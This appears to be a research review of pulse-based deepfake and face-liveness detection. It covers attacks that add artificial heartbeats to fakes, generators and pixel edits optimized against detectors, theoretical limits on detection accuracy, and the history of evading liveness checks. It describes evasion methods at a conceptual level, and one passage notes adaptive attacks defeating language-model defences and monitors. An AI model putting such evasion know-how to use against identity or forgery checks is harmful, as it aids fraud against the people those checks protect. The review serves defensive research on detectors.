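The attacks required knowing only how skin colour reveals a pulse. PulseEdit never uses a detector's code, training data or scores. Its target signal was artificial for the masks and, for each deepfake, came from the corresponding real video. The maker of a face swap normally has that video, but the maker of a talking face has no driver video and would have to use another person's pulse or an artificial one.

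The tests did not include an adaptive attacker, who could start from PulseEdit and keep only the changes that help evade detection. The measured losses are therefore closer to the minimum a defender should expect than to the worst case, at least for these detectors and this kind of footage.

Chen and colleagues also ran an older program that removes the pulse from a video without adding a new one. It did not significantly reduce any of the three detectors' performance. They explain that fakes contain mostly noise where a pulse should be, so there is little to remove. The comparison suggests that PulseEdit succeeded because of the signal it added, since disturbing the skin colour was not enough, but it doesn't show which part of that signal mattered.

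### Detecting the edit

Neighbouring pixels in a camera image tend to vary together, but PulseEdit rounds each pixel's value up or down separately, which leaves a fine random pattern. This pattern resembles the result of hiding a secret message in a picture, so Chen and colleagues tried two programs that search for hidden messages, one with hand-designed features and the other a neural network.

In uncompressed frames, both programs detected even the weakest edits with an AUC above 0.99. Compressing the videos lowered the AUC by more than 0.4 for the hand-designed program and by more than 0.2 for the neural network. Compression discards the fine pattern but keeps much of the added pulse, which covers the whole face and changes slowly. This defence is therefore mainly useful to someone who can obtain the original frames, and much less useful for videos from social media or a video call.

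*Detection of Photoplethysmography Manipulation in Video Forgery* (Lin, Maiorana and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector built specifically for edited pulses. It combines two networks. One, like the programs Chen and colleagues used, looks for fine pixel traces in single frames. The other takes a map of colour changes across the face and looks for regions whose pulses don't match.

They had noticed that edited pulses can be uneven across the face. In one real video they examined, the measured heart rate was off by 1.0 beats per minute on the forehead and 1.2 on the cheeks. In an edited video, the heart rate was roughly right for the whole face, with an error of 3.3, but it was off by 5.0 on the forehead and 6.6 on the cheeks.

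Lin and colleagues trained and tested their detector on 303 real clips, each 20 seconds long, and an edited version of every clip. The people in the test clips did not appear in the training clips. The table compares the detector with its two parts and with networks designed for other tasks.

| Detector | AUC on edited pulses |
|---|---|
| Both networks together | 0.948 |
| Pixel traces only | 0.917 |
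| Map of colour changes only | 0.909 |
| PhysNet, a pulse-measuring network retrained for the task | 0.785 |
| Xception, a common deepfake detector | 0.615 |
| MesoNet, a common deepfake detector | 0.557 |

The combined detector classified 88.9% of the test clips correctly. Xception and MesoNet did little better than guessing, presumably because the face in an edited clip is real and shows no visible signs of forgery.

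These scores don't show that the detector would have caught the edits that fooled FakeCatcher. A single editor, which another group had built to create training data for extractors, produced all the edited clips used for training and testing. Chen and colleagues had found their chosen heart rate in each part of the face they measured, so the mismatch between regions may be a weakness of the editor used in this test. The clips also came from recordings stored without lossy compression, where pixel traces are easiest to find, and Lin and colleagues report no results for compressed video.

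The detector was also not tested against an attacker who knew about it. Such an attacker could make the program that chooses the edit penalize uneven pulses or unnatural pixel patterns. Chen and colleagues suggest that a future version of the attack could account for the relation between neighbouring pixels and hide its own traces.

Another possible response is to train liveness detectors on artificial pulses. In *Improving Face Liveness Detection Robustness with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Padnevych, Semedo and colleagues trained two networks against each other, one to generate pulse waveforms and the other to tell them from real ones. They then trained several liveness classifiers on real pulses, signals from photos and masks, and the generated waveforms. The best classifier reached an AUC of 0.985 on generated pulses alone and 0.936 on a mixture of all the attacks.

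The results suggest that the generated pulses differed noticeably from real ones, though the researchers describe the two as very similar. A classifier separated them with an AUC of 0.985, which would have been impossible if the generator had matched real pulses closely. The same type of classifier reached only 0.902 when separating real faces from ordinary photos and masks, so the generated pulses were easier to detect than those simpler fakes.

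The test may also have been too easy. The clips came from six volunteers, and each five-second clip started one second after the previous one, so neighbouring clips share four seconds of video. The test set is almost exactly 15% of the clips, and the validation set almost exactly 15% of the rest, which suggests that a program split the clips at random. If so, many test clips were near-copies of training clips. The generated pulses in the test also came from the same kind of generator as those in training, so the test doesn't show how the classifiers would handle pulses from PulseEdit or from a real person's recording.

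### Why an added pulse fools some programs and not others

In the synthetic-pulse test by Harraq and Aldwairi, an added pulse raised the share of fakes that passed as real only from 2.0% to 2.5%, which seems to conflict with the results of these attacks. The difference between extractors and classifiers explains most of the conflict. An attacker can mislead an extractor just by creating the highest peak in the spectrum. A classifier can respond to any property of the signal, including one that a new peak at 1.2 Hz may barely change.

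Harraq and Aldwairi's classifier responded mainly to frame-to-frame colour alternation, which made up 26% of the signal's power in talking faces and 1.4% in real videos. If an attacker adds a pulse that increases the total power by a third, the same alternation makes up only about 20% of the power (26/133), still far above the level in real videos. The classifier receives signals scaled to a standard size, so this dilution may be why a pulse of twice the power let slightly more fakes through (6.2%).

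PulseEdit's success against FakeCatcher is harder to explain, because FakeCatcher is also a classifier. It may depend on a heartbeat more than the simpler classifier does. The two experiments are hard to compare, because Harraq and Aldwairi added their pulse to signals extracted from talking faces, whereas Chen and colleagues edited whole videos from Celeb-DF.

It is also possible that something other than the heartbeat fooled FakeCatcher. Harraq and Aldwairi added a plain wave at one frequency. Chen and colleagues copied a signal from the real video, which probably contained colour changes besides the pulse, such as those from movement and lighting. PulseEdit also adds the same signal to the whole face, which makes the signals from different regions more alike, and FakeCatcher's designers built it around the idea that these signals agree in a real face. A shared fluctuation unlike a heartbeat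 might have worked just as well.

Chen and colleagues could have separated these explanations by editing the fakes twice, once with only the pulse-band part of the real signal and once with only the rest. If the pulse-band edit alone had lowered FakeCatcher's AUC to 0.57, the result would be good evidence that the network responds to something like a heartbeat. It would also mean that an attacker can supply that signal with a program that has never been run against the network.

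A defender might require both a plausible pulse and a natural amount of flicker, so that neither an added pulse nor smoothing would be enough alone. But an attacker could make both edits, which hardly interfere with each other because a heartbeat lies below 4 Hz and the alternation that gave away the talking faces lies above 12 Hz. None of these studies tested a detector against the combination.

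## Generators with a pulse or a detector in their training objective

PulseEdit alters existing videos, but developers can also change what a generator learns. A neural network learns by reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its output is from what the developer wants. Including a pulse extractor's reading in the loss trains the network to produce a chosen heartbeat, while including a detector's score trains it to produce output that the detector accepts as real.

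Several groups have trained networks to add a pulse signal to face videos, and others have optimized fakes against detectors that examine images. But no one appears to have published a study of a face generator trained against a pulse-based detector, so the evidence on whether the detector would still work against such a generator is indirect.

### Giving a synthetic face a pulse

Researchers began adding pulses to synthetic faces at about the same time as others began detecting deepfakes by their lack of a pulse. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* cites 2019 work by Ciftci and Yin, two of FakeCatcher's three creators, that built a pulse into generated faces. They wanted training data for pulse extractors, as did most of the researchers who followed them. Extractors learn from videos of people wearing pulse sensors, and such videos are scarce.

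*Synthetic Generation of Face Videos with Plethysmograph Physiology* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that makes a face video from only a photograph and a recorded pulse curve. The program fits a 3D model to the face and separates skin colour from lighting. It then uses a physical model of light in skin to estimate how much blood lies under each point. To make the video, it varies these blood values in proportion to the pulse curve, recalculates the skin colour for every frame and adds small random head movements. Because a formula supplies the pulse, no part of the training rewards a realistic one.

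To see how useful the videos were, they trained PhysNet, a pulse-measuring network, on different material and tested it on real people.

| PhysNet's training videos | Error, all skin tones (beats/min) | Error, darkest skin tones (beats/min) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 1.06 | 2.61 |
| Synthetic | 2.06 | 4.96 |
| Both | 0.71 | 1.55 |

A network trained only on synthetic pulses could measure real ones with an error of about two beats per minute. POS, which needs no training, had an error of 4.27. The synthetic pulse must resemble a real one fairly closely, although the face came from a still photograph. Someone making a talking-face video could add a pulse in the same way.

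The imitation is still simplified, because every point on the face gets its extra blood at the same moment and in the same proportion, whereas a real pulse varies across the skin. *Heartian* (Fan, Echevarria et al., 2026) tries to include this variation. It starts from a 3D avatar of a particular person and trains a small network to vary the avatar's skin colour, which normally stays constant. Each beat has a main peak and a smaller second one, as in a sensor recording, and its shape can differ between parts of the face and from one beat to the next.

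Fan and colleagues measured heart rate directly from the avatar's skin colours with an average error of 0.29 beats per minute over 152 recordings. Rendering the avatar as video made the pulse harder to measure. On one dataset, the POS method was off by 1.53 beats per minute and an extractor trained on moving heads by 0.97. On another, the errors were 14.23 and 4.74. The researchers attribute these larger errors to slight jitter in the avatar from frame to frame.

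That jitter might well lead a classifier that responds to flicker, like the one Harraq and Aldwairi tested, to reject an avatar with an excellent pulse. A detector could also check the color channels, since the avatar's pulse changes only green, while a real pulse changes red and blue as well. Fan and colleagues report tests with pulse extractors, but none with a deepfake detector.

### Putting an extractor in the loss

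*Augmentation of rPPG Benchmark Datasets* (Hsieh, Chung and Hsu, 2022) trains one network to remove the pulse from a video and another to insert a new one. A pulse extractor measures the signal in each network's output, and the loss falls as that signal gets closer to the intended one. For the first network, the intended signal is taken from a corner of the background, where there is no pulse. The paper also trains the second network on a single frame repeated many times, so that it learns to add a pulse to a still picture.

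When Hsieh and colleagues trained their networks using only the loss term based on the extractor's reading, the networks ruined the picture, with a typical pixel error of more than half the brightness range. An extractor trained on the resulting videos estimated real heart rates with an error of 44.79 beats per minute. The networks had presumably learned to lower the loss without producing anything like a heartbeat. Adding terms that keep the picture close to the original reduced the heart-rate error to 0.71, almost as low as training on real videos (0.66).

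Lin and colleagues trained their detector to recognize clips made by this editor. Their result is the closest thing so far to a test with a retrained detector, and it favours the defender, but nobody then retrained the editor against Lin's detector.

Zhou and colleagues moved heart-rate editing into the internal representation of a video model. A network compresses the clip into a code, further layers change the code to match a prompt such as "Heart rate 100 bpm", and a decoder turns it back into video. Many current video generators use the same kind of code, so Zhou and colleagues suggest attaching their program to one to give generated people a heart rate that suits the scene, such as a fast one for a runner.

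In general form, their loss is

loss = image difference + a × (1 − correlation) + b × frequency error

The first term compares the edited frames with the originals. The second correlates the pulse that POS extracts from the edited video with a smooth wave at the requested heart rate. It is zero for a perfect match and about equal to its weight, *a*, for an unrelated signal. The last term measures how far the pulse's strongest frequency is from the requested one. The weights *a* and *b* set how much the two pulse terms count relative to the picture term.

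Correlation depends on a signal's shape but not its size, so a pulse five times too strong would score as well as a natural one, and only the image term would penalize it. The target is also a perfectly regular wave, although the time between real heartbeats varies slightly. A detector could check pulse strength and beat-to-beat variation, but a developer could just as easily add both to the loss.

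On PURE, a dataset of 10 people, the measured heart rate differed from the requested one by an average of 10.00 beats per minute. The requested rates were 60, 80, 100 and 120, so a program that always produced 90 would have been off by 20 on average. The edit clearly works, but not precisely. Some of the error may come from the measurement, because the program processes clips of 128 frames, or about four seconds, and the spectrum of such a short clip has only one point every 14 beats per minute.

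Before editing, the paper's measured heart rates on PURE were on average 41.80 beats per minute away from 80, which is implausible for people who are mostly at rest. POS may have measured the heart rate wrongly in many of the original clips, so the improvement from editing is probably smaller than it looks. The paper's percentage errors also don't match its errors in beats per minute. An error of 9.22 beats is 15% of the requested 60, but the paper lists 8.20%.

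The peak signal-to-noise ratio, a common measure of how closely two images match, averaged 38.96 dB. This corresponds to a typical error of about three brightness levels out of 256 per pixel, ten times the 0.3-level pulse in the earlier example. Viewers would hardly notice the error, and an extractor removes most of it by averaging over the face, but a detector that looks for fine pixel traces might find it.

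The network seems not to have learned to exploit a peculiarity of POS, even though POS both guided the training and measured the result. At a requested 120 beats per minute, six other extractors had errors between 10.07 and 14.54, compared with 10.36 for POS. This matters for an attacker who doesn't know which extractor a detector uses. Zhou and colleagues mention deceiving "biometric-based authentication" as a possible misuse, but they did not test their videos on any deepfake detector or liveness check.

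These experiments also weaken technical doubts about training a generator against a pulse-based detector. Training requires calculating how a small change in each pixel would change the detector's score, and this calculation must pass through the averaging and filtering that turn a video into a pulse. Hsieh and Zhou both passed it through an extractor. Many pulse-based detectors consist of an extractor followed by a neural classifier, which the calculation passes through easily. If a detector has steps that block the calculation, such as a hard decision about which pixels are skin, an attacker could train a similar network to stand in for the detector.

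### Optimizing fakes against detectors

Nobody has published such an attack on a pulse-based detector, but attacks on image detectors go back to at least 2020. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector that recognized fakes from many generators after training on only one. An attacker with full access to the detector can calculate whether brightening or darkening each pixel would lower the fake score, adjust all the pixels slightly to lower it, and repeat.

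| Access to the detector | What changes | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Each pixel, by at most one level | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| Full | A patch covering 1% of the image, the same for every fake | 0.97 | 0.085 |
| Full | One input to the generator, the same for every fake | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| None, only a stand-in | Each pixel, by at most one level | 0.96 | 0.22 |

In all four attacks, the detector usually scored the altered fakes as more real than genuine photographs. In the third attack, the most relevant to generators, Carlini and Farid left the generator's network unchanged and searched for an input that made the detector classify its pictures as real. They found one that worked for pictures in general, so the generator could already produce fakes that this detector would miss.

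The attack without access to the target detector optimized the fakes against a separately trained detector, which was noticeably worse than the target (AUC 0.85). The altered fakes also fooled the target, probably because the two detectors had learned similar features. Keeping a detector secret therefore gives limited protection if an attacker can guess roughly how it works.

*Adversarial Deepfakes* (2020), by Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, extended the method to video. They altered the face in every frame, using changes designed to still work after compression. A news article from the researchers' university, *Deepfake detectors can be defeated, computer scientists show for the first time* (Patringenaru, 2021), gives the success rates. With full access to the detector, the attack succeeded on more than 99% of uncompressed videos and 84.96% of compressed ones. When the researchers could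 only submit frames and see the detector's scores, it succeeded on 86.43% of uncompressed videos and 78.33% of compressed ones.

The detectors in both studies judge individual pictures. A pulse-based detector would resist these particular attacks better because it averages many skin pixels. If 10,000 pixels each change by one brightness level in random directions, their average moves by only about 0.01 levels, much less than a pulse moves it. But an adaptive attacker can move all the pixels together, as someone adding a pulse does, and averaging doesn't protect against that.

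An attack on one pulse-based detector may not work on another. A fake optimized against Harraq and Aldwairi's CHROM classifier, which relied on flicker, might not fool their RhythmFormer classifier, which depended more on the pulse band. Several detectors with different pulse extractors could be harder to fool than one, though nobody has tested this against an adaptive attacker.

An attacker may not need to optimize anything. Carlini and Farid note that if a detector catches 90% of fakes, someone who keeps uploading different ones will need ten attempts on average to get past it. PulseGuard, which misses about a quarter of fake windows at its equal-error threshold, would take about four attempts. Both averages assume that the attempts are independent, which is unlikely if the fakes all come from the same generator.

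### From altered pictures to trained generators

In the 2020 attacks, the attacker usually had to optimize each image separately. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) describes a network that, once trained, can turn any new generated image into a nearly identical one in a single pass. Its training loss combines a stand-in detector's score with the difference between the two images. In the paper's experiments, the network learned to fool the stand-in early in training, while image quality was still improving.

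*Where Detectors Fail* (2026) tunes the image generator itself on a detector's scores. This is a still-image version of almost exactly the attack that nobody has tried on pulse-based detectors. The purpose is defensive, because the images that get past the detector expose its weak spots.

Like Hsieh's networks, these generators can learn unwanted shortcuts. *Where Detectors Fail* includes a term for visual quality because the detector's feedback alone can lead to implausible pictures. *SPARED* (2026) describes the same problem for a network that edits photographs. If the network were rewarded only for deceiving the detector, it could return the photograph almost unchanged or produce something unlike any photograph. *SPARED* therefore rewards an edit only if it also follows the instruction. A generator trained against a pulse-based detector might learn to hold the head unnaturally still or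 to blur the skin, and its developer would need a term to prevent that.

Researchers disagree about how much a defender gains by training on such fakes. Hussain and colleagues recommended training the detector continually on new fakes that an attacker keeps producing. Carlini and Farid were more doubtful, because such training had given only limited protection in ordinary image recognition and they considered detecting synthetic images a harder problem.

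Recent studies mostly follow the first view. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) retrains two detectors on their original data plus 6,000 images made to deceive a detector. *SPARED* alternates between the attacker and the detector, updating the detector in every round so that the attacker always faces the latest version. Retraining can teach a detector to recognize attacks it has seen, but someone can then train a new attacker against the updated detector.

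Whether a detector survives depends partly on whether its developer or the forger adapts last. A social network has to publish its decision within minutes, and a forger can keep adjusting fakes until one passes. A fact-checker who examines the same video a year later can use a detector trained on that forger's methods. A pulse-based detector might therefore remain useful for investigating old videos after it becomes unreliable for live calls.

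### The missing experiment

To settle the question directly, researchers would need to train a face generator against a pulse-based detector, test the fakes on other detectors, and then retrain all the detectors on the new fakes. Each published study covers only part of this. Harraq and Aldwairi tested PulseGuard on unfamiliar generators, and Chen and colleagues tested FakeCatcher on edited pulses, but neither study used a generator trained against the detector.

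The experiment would need recordings with a measured pulse, such as those Yang and colleagues have already used to make fakes. With a sensor reading for each video, researchers could determine whether the generator had learned to copy the driver's heartbeat more faithfully, invent a plausible one, or ignore the pulse and reduce flicker. The detector's score alone would not distinguish between these outcomes.

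A test of these generators should include both a face-swap generator and a talking-face generator, because only the former can inherit a pulse. Each would need three versions: one with extra training on the ordinary loss, one with a pulse extractor added to that loss, and one with a detector added to it. The first is a necessary control because extra training alone may reduce flicker and lower a detector's AUC. Comparing the other two would show whether a convincing pulse is enough to evade the detector or whether the attacker needs the detector's scores.

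The test detectors should use a different extractor, training data and design from the detector used to train the generator. Yang's combined detector, which compares the pulse with facial behaviour, is a good candidate. It reached an AUC of 0.928 on face swaps and 0.968 on motion transfers, and it might still catch fakes from a generator that had learned to fool a purely pulse-based detector.

Assuming the generator succeeds against the detector it trained with, there are three main possibilities:

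| AUC of other detectors | AUC after retraining on the new fakes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | Stays high | The generator exploited a peculiarity of one detector |
| Falls | Recovers | The detectors shared a weakness, but the new fakes have other flaws |
| Falls | Stays low | The generator removed most of what these detectors can measure |

The generator would probably fool the detector it trained with. In *Pulse or Provenance?*, smoothing the extracted traces was enough to get most talking faces past the classifier, and image detectors have failed badly against attackers with full access. The AUC of other detectors would likely fall too if they rely on the same flicker. It is much harder to predict whether retraining would help, because Lin's detector never faced an editor that had trained against it.

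Researchers would therefore have to retrain both the generator and the detector over several rounds and report the detector's AUC after each round, at several levels of compression. They should also count how many detector scores the attacker used, because a company's query limit helps only against attacks that need many queries.

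## What theory says about features that can be imitated

Any detector's performance has a mathematical limit that depends on how much real and fake videos differ in whatever the detector measures. This limit applies even before anyone trains a generator against the detector.

### A ceiling on AUC

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between real and fake videos. A yes-or-no test, such as whether a video's strongest colour frequency is above 1.5 Hz, may pass real and fake videos at different rates. TV is the largest difference in pass rates that any such test can produce. It is 0 if the two groups are identical and 1 if some test separates them perfectly.

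A detector with a fixed threshold is one of these tests, so the share of fakes it catches is at most the share of real videos it wrongly flags plus TV. If TV is 0.2 and the detector flags 10% of real videos, it catches at most 30% of fakes.

AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of fakes caught against the share of real videos flagged. At every point, the curve's height is at most the false-alarm rate plus TV, and never more than 1. This cuts a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV off the top corner of the plot, so

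AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) derived this bound for text from language models in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, but their proof holds for any two distributions. A TV of 0.5 allows an AUC of up to 0.875, and a TV of 0.2 allows up to 0.68. To catch 90% of fakes while flagging only 1% of real videos, a detector needs a TV of at least 0.89.

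The AUC can be lower than the ceiling. For example, if the detector's scores for real and fake videos follow bell curves of equal width with a TV of 0.2 between them, its AUC is about 0.64.

The formula also gives a lower bound on TV from a measured AUC. Harraq and Aldwairi's CHROM classifier had an AUC of 0.998 on talking faces, which implies a TV of at least 0.94 between the real and fake traces in that dataset. Those generators were far from matching real video, although part of the distance may come from recording and file processing.

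Researchers disagree about whether generators will ever close the gap between real and fake images. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, point out that once real and fake images have the same distribution, no detector can beat always guessing the more common class. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) assumes that a gap always remains and concludes that detection is always possible. Each conclusion follows from its assumption about how close generators will get.

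Aczel and colleagues trained generators on 19 datasets of small images. Their strongest type of detector was almost perfectly accurate on most of the datasets, but they did not train the generators to fool the detectors. The fakes were hardest to detect in the simplest datasets, which the generators learned almost perfectly. If the same is true of video, pulse-based detectors are at a disadvantage, because a pulse waveform is much simpler than a moving face.

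### Matching a single feature

A pulse-based detector reduces a video to a colour trace, or a map of such traces, so it gives two videos with the same trace the same score. Its maximum AUC therefore depends on the distance between the distributions of real and fake traces, which is never larger than the distance between the distributions of real and fake videos and can be much smaller.

A generator can defeat a detector that reads only one feature by matching that feature alone. Suppose a generator makes faces with obviously wrong teeth but nearly natural colour traces. The TV between whole videos may be close to 1 while the TV between traces is only 0.2. A classifier that receives only the traces then cannot have an AUC above 0.68, however large its network or training set.

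To match a feature, a generator must reproduce its whole distribution. If every fake had a pulse of exactly 72 beats per minute, the average might be right, but a detector could easily learn to flag that value. The fakes would need a natural spread of heart rates, pulse strengths and waveforms, to the extent that the detector measures them.

Fooling one detector takes less than matching the feature's distribution, because the attacker only needs scores on the right side of that detector's threshold. Fakes can even score as more real than genuine material, as they did with the image detector that Carlini and Farid attacked. Retraining may fix a detector fooled this way, but not if the generator has matched the feature's distribution, because the feature then no longer distinguishes fakes from real videos.

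A defender can raise the limit on detection accuracy by measuring more features, especially how they vary together. For example, a generator might produce natural pulses and natural head movements but fail to reproduce the way movement disturbs the measured pulse. The attacker would then have to reproduce that relationship too.

Compression has the opposite effect. If a platform compresses real and fake videos in the same way, the TV between them can only stay the same or fall. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (2023) derives a related limit for deepfake detectors that must give the same result when someone adds noise to an image. The more noise a detector must tolerate, the lower its maximum AUC.

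### Whether more footage helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied to Sadasivan and colleagues that a defender with many samples can still detect generated text even when accuracy on a single sample is limited. In their analysis, the number of independent samples needed for a given AUC grows in proportion to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and generated text. Halving that distance quadruples the number of samples needed, but detection remains possible unless the distance is exactly zero.

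For example, suppose a detector scores short windows of video and, on average, scores fakes 0.2 standard deviations higher than real videos. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUC for a single window is about 0.56. Averaging 100 independent windows divides the standard deviation by ten, so the separation becomes two standard deviations and the AUC rises to about 0.92.

When Chakraborty and colleagues gave a simple text classifier two samples instead of one, its AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a second independent sample should raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so the classifier trained on pairs probably had some other advantage.

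*Limits of Deepfake Detection* (Agarwal and Varshney, 2019) applied similar mathematics to deepfake images, with pixels as the samples. If the total variation distance between real and fake pixels were only 0.01, its formula would put the error rate for a million-pixel image below one in a billion billion. That is far too optimistic for actual images because the formula treats pixels as independent, a simplification that Agarwal and Varshney acknowledge.

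Windows from one video are not independent either. They share the same person, lamp, camera and compression, so if a flickering lamp makes one window look fake, it will probably do the same to the next. When every pair of windows has a correlation of ρ, the average of n windows is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 100 windows are worth about nine. The AUC in the example then reaches 0.67 instead of 0.92, and even an endless video would add less than 0.01.

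Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a version of their result for dependent samples, in which the number of samples required grows with the size of each group of related samples. This helps a defender who can collect many separate groups. A social network might have 100 videos from one account, filmed on different days and in different rooms, similar to the paper's example of a suspected bot account. An identity check usually has only a few seconds of video from a single session.

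Even when a defender has plenty of independent footage, an attacker can add a statistic calculated over ten minutes or over 100 videos to the generator's loss, like any other feature. Zhou and colleagues' heart-rate editor processes about four seconds at a time, so its loss doesn't cover how a pulse drifts over several minutes. Training on longer clips needs more memory and data, but a separate program could plan the heart rate for the whole video and pass the plan to the generator one short section at a time. Long-run statistics therefore help defenders mainly until attackers start to optimize for them.

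### What adversarial training would reach

Training a generator against a detector is an old idea. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks learn together. The generator makes samples, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample is real. The paper compares the two networks to counterfeiters and police. Unlike the counterfeiters in FakeCatcher's banknote comparison, the counterfeiters in this comparison receive a verdict on every note, so they don't need to know how real notes are made.

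For a given sample x, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_fake(x))

where p_real and p_fake are how common x is among real and fake samples. If a certain pulse trace is three times as common in real videos, the output is 0.75, and the generator can lower its loss by producing that trace more often. This pressure disappears only when every trace is equally common in both groups. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for everything, which means an AUC of 0.5. If the discriminator receives only pulse traces, the equilibrium requires a match in those traces and nothing else.

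The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum in every round, but real training meets neither condition. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) showed that with a limited discriminator and a limited number of samples, the generator can fool the discriminator while its output is still far from the real distribution. For instance, a generator might memorize a few thousand real pulse waveforms and replay them. The discriminator might not detect this, but an investigator with many of the fakes could find the repeats.

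Training may also never settle. Arora and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors, where every fixed choice loses to another. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) shows that some GAN games have no stable point at which neither network can improve by changing slightly. If a generator were trained against a heartbeat detector, the generator might remove flicker, the detector might switch to checking the shape of the pulse, and the generator might then improve the shape but let some flicker return. The detector's measured AUC would depend on when the researchers stopped training.

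Fakes from a GAN may therefore still contain flaws that a different detector can find. But an attacker only needs to get past the detector in use, not reach an equilibrium. A near-perfect detector also offers little protection at the start of training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a discriminator that rejects fakes with great confidence gives the generator too little information to learn from, but that a small change to the generator's loss fixes this.

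### Who moves last

Once a detector is fixed and public, attackers have as long as they like to adapt to it. The developer can retrain it, but attackers can then adapt to the new version. *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts* (2026) tries to anticipate this by including a simulated attacker in the detector's training. The attacker changes the detector's internal representation of each video, and the loss rewards correct answers both with and without the change. This should help most against real attackers who resemble the simulated one.

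Keeping a detector secret forces attackers to guess how it works. *Making Generated Images Hard To Spot* (2021) notes that small pixel changes designed for one forensic detector often fail on others, and proposes a trained attack that transfers better to other detectors. Attackers can also learn about a secret detector from each score it returns to them. Sadasivan and colleagues tested this with a program that rewords text from GPT-2, an early language model. A single rewording reduced one detector's AUC from 0.993 to 0.726. When they made ten rewordings and kept the one that the detector rated least suspicious, the AUC fell to 0.464. A larger detector still had an AUC of 0.983 after the same attack.

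In a random challenge, the detector chooses an instruction or signal during the session, after the attacker has finished training, and checks whether the video shows the correct response. If there are only four possible challenges, an attacker can prepare four videos. A sequence of 20 random two-way choices has more than a million possible versions, which makes preparation impractical. But an attacker whose generator can produce the correct response quickly enough doesn't need to prepare, so randomness helps only if responding live is also difficult.

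### When a feature keeps its value

A feature that attackers could imitate may still be useful if imitation costs more than the fraud earns. If training a generator costs $20,000 and increases the expected earnings from each attempt by $100, the attacker recovers the cost after 200 attempts. That cost could deter someone who wants to deceive one person, but not a group that attacks thousands of accounts or sells the generator to others. Imitating a pulse probably costs less than the fraud earns, since researchers have already added one to finished videos and still photographs.

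Defenders can also deny attackers feedback. A laboratory that examines evidence for a court can run its detector privately and limit who sees the scores. A liveness check can't withhold all feedback, because it has to accept or reject everyone who tries, and each decision gives an attacker some information.

A feature can also survive if the correct answer depends on something that nobody knows in advance and that the defender can verify. The exact timing of a person's next heartbeats is hard to predict, but a detector with only the video can't verify it, so it has to accept any plausible pulse. A trusted sensor on the person's finger during the call would measure the true timing to compare with the video, but most checks have no such sensor.

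### Testing a defence against attacks made for it

In adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems, researchers count a defence as robust only after it has withstood adaptive attacks, which are designed specifically to defeat it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 published defences against small input changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The developers of almost all these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13.

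Their attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, where many developers had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it. Complicated defences often depended on only one or two components, so attacking those was enough. The same could easily be true of a pulse-based detector with many processing steps if most of its accuracy comes from flicker. Another effective method was to alter an input so that its internal features matched those of an ordinary one, which is a practical version of matching only what the detector measures.

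*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the rule for language models. Its attacks defeated 12 defences, with success rates above 90% in most cases, although most of the defences had originally reported rates near zero. The same reasoning applies to any monitor whose verdict becomes a training target.

No published pulse-based detector has passed a test against generators optimized to defeat it. A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, while a failed one may only mean that the attacker chose a poor method. Developers who report that a detector survived should therefore say which attacks they tried, how they adapted them to the detector and how much computing time they allowed.

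## Liveness checks in use: the record since blink detection

Attackers were adapting to liveness checks before deepfakes existed. A typical check looks for a cue, such as a blink, that one kind of fake lacks, and attackers switch to a kind of fake that has it. For blinking, the switch took weeks. The heartbeat has lasted longer as a cue, but attackers have had much less reason to imitate it.

### Photos, screens and masks

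Early face-recognition logins compared the camera image with a stored face but did not check that a living person was there. Duc and Minh showed at the 2009 Black Hat security conference that photographs could unlock laptops from three large manufacturers.

*Eyeblink-based Anti-Spoofing in Face Recognition from a Generic Webcamera* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2007) had already described a defence in which the program waits for a blink, which a printed photograph cannot produce. Other programs analysed movement. When a person turns their head, the nose shifts more than the ears because it is closer to the camera, whereas a flat photograph moves as one surface.

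Google added an optional blink check to Android's face unlock in the summer of 2012. By August, the news site Android Police had reported that a photograph with simple edits could pass it.

A video replayed on a screen defeats a blink check without any editing, because the person in the recording blinks. Chingovska, Anjos and Marcel (2012) published a collection of photo and replay attacks on 50 people so that researchers could test defences against both. Some defences check for traces of the screen, such as reflections or an unnatural texture. Others require a movement chosen at random, which an old recording is unlikely to contain.

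A person wearing a 3D mask can follow such instructions, and their own eyes blink behind the holes. In 2016, two groups proposed checking for a pulse to detect masks. They reasoned that a mask hides the skin and has no blood flow. Liu and colleagues proposed one of the detectors, which Chen and colleagues later tested with PulseEdit. *Generalized face anti-spoofing by detecting pulse from face videos*, by Li, Komulainen and colleagues, proposed the other. This second detector also recognized a more realistic type of mask that was missing from its training data, while detectors that relied on skin texture failed on it.

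Li, Komulainen and colleagues added a colour texture check to detect replayed video, rather than relying on the pulse. A recording of a living person can contain that person's pulse, and a good screen may reproduce some of it. This form of inherited pulse was therefore a problem for pulse checks years before anyone measured an inherited pulse in a deepfake.

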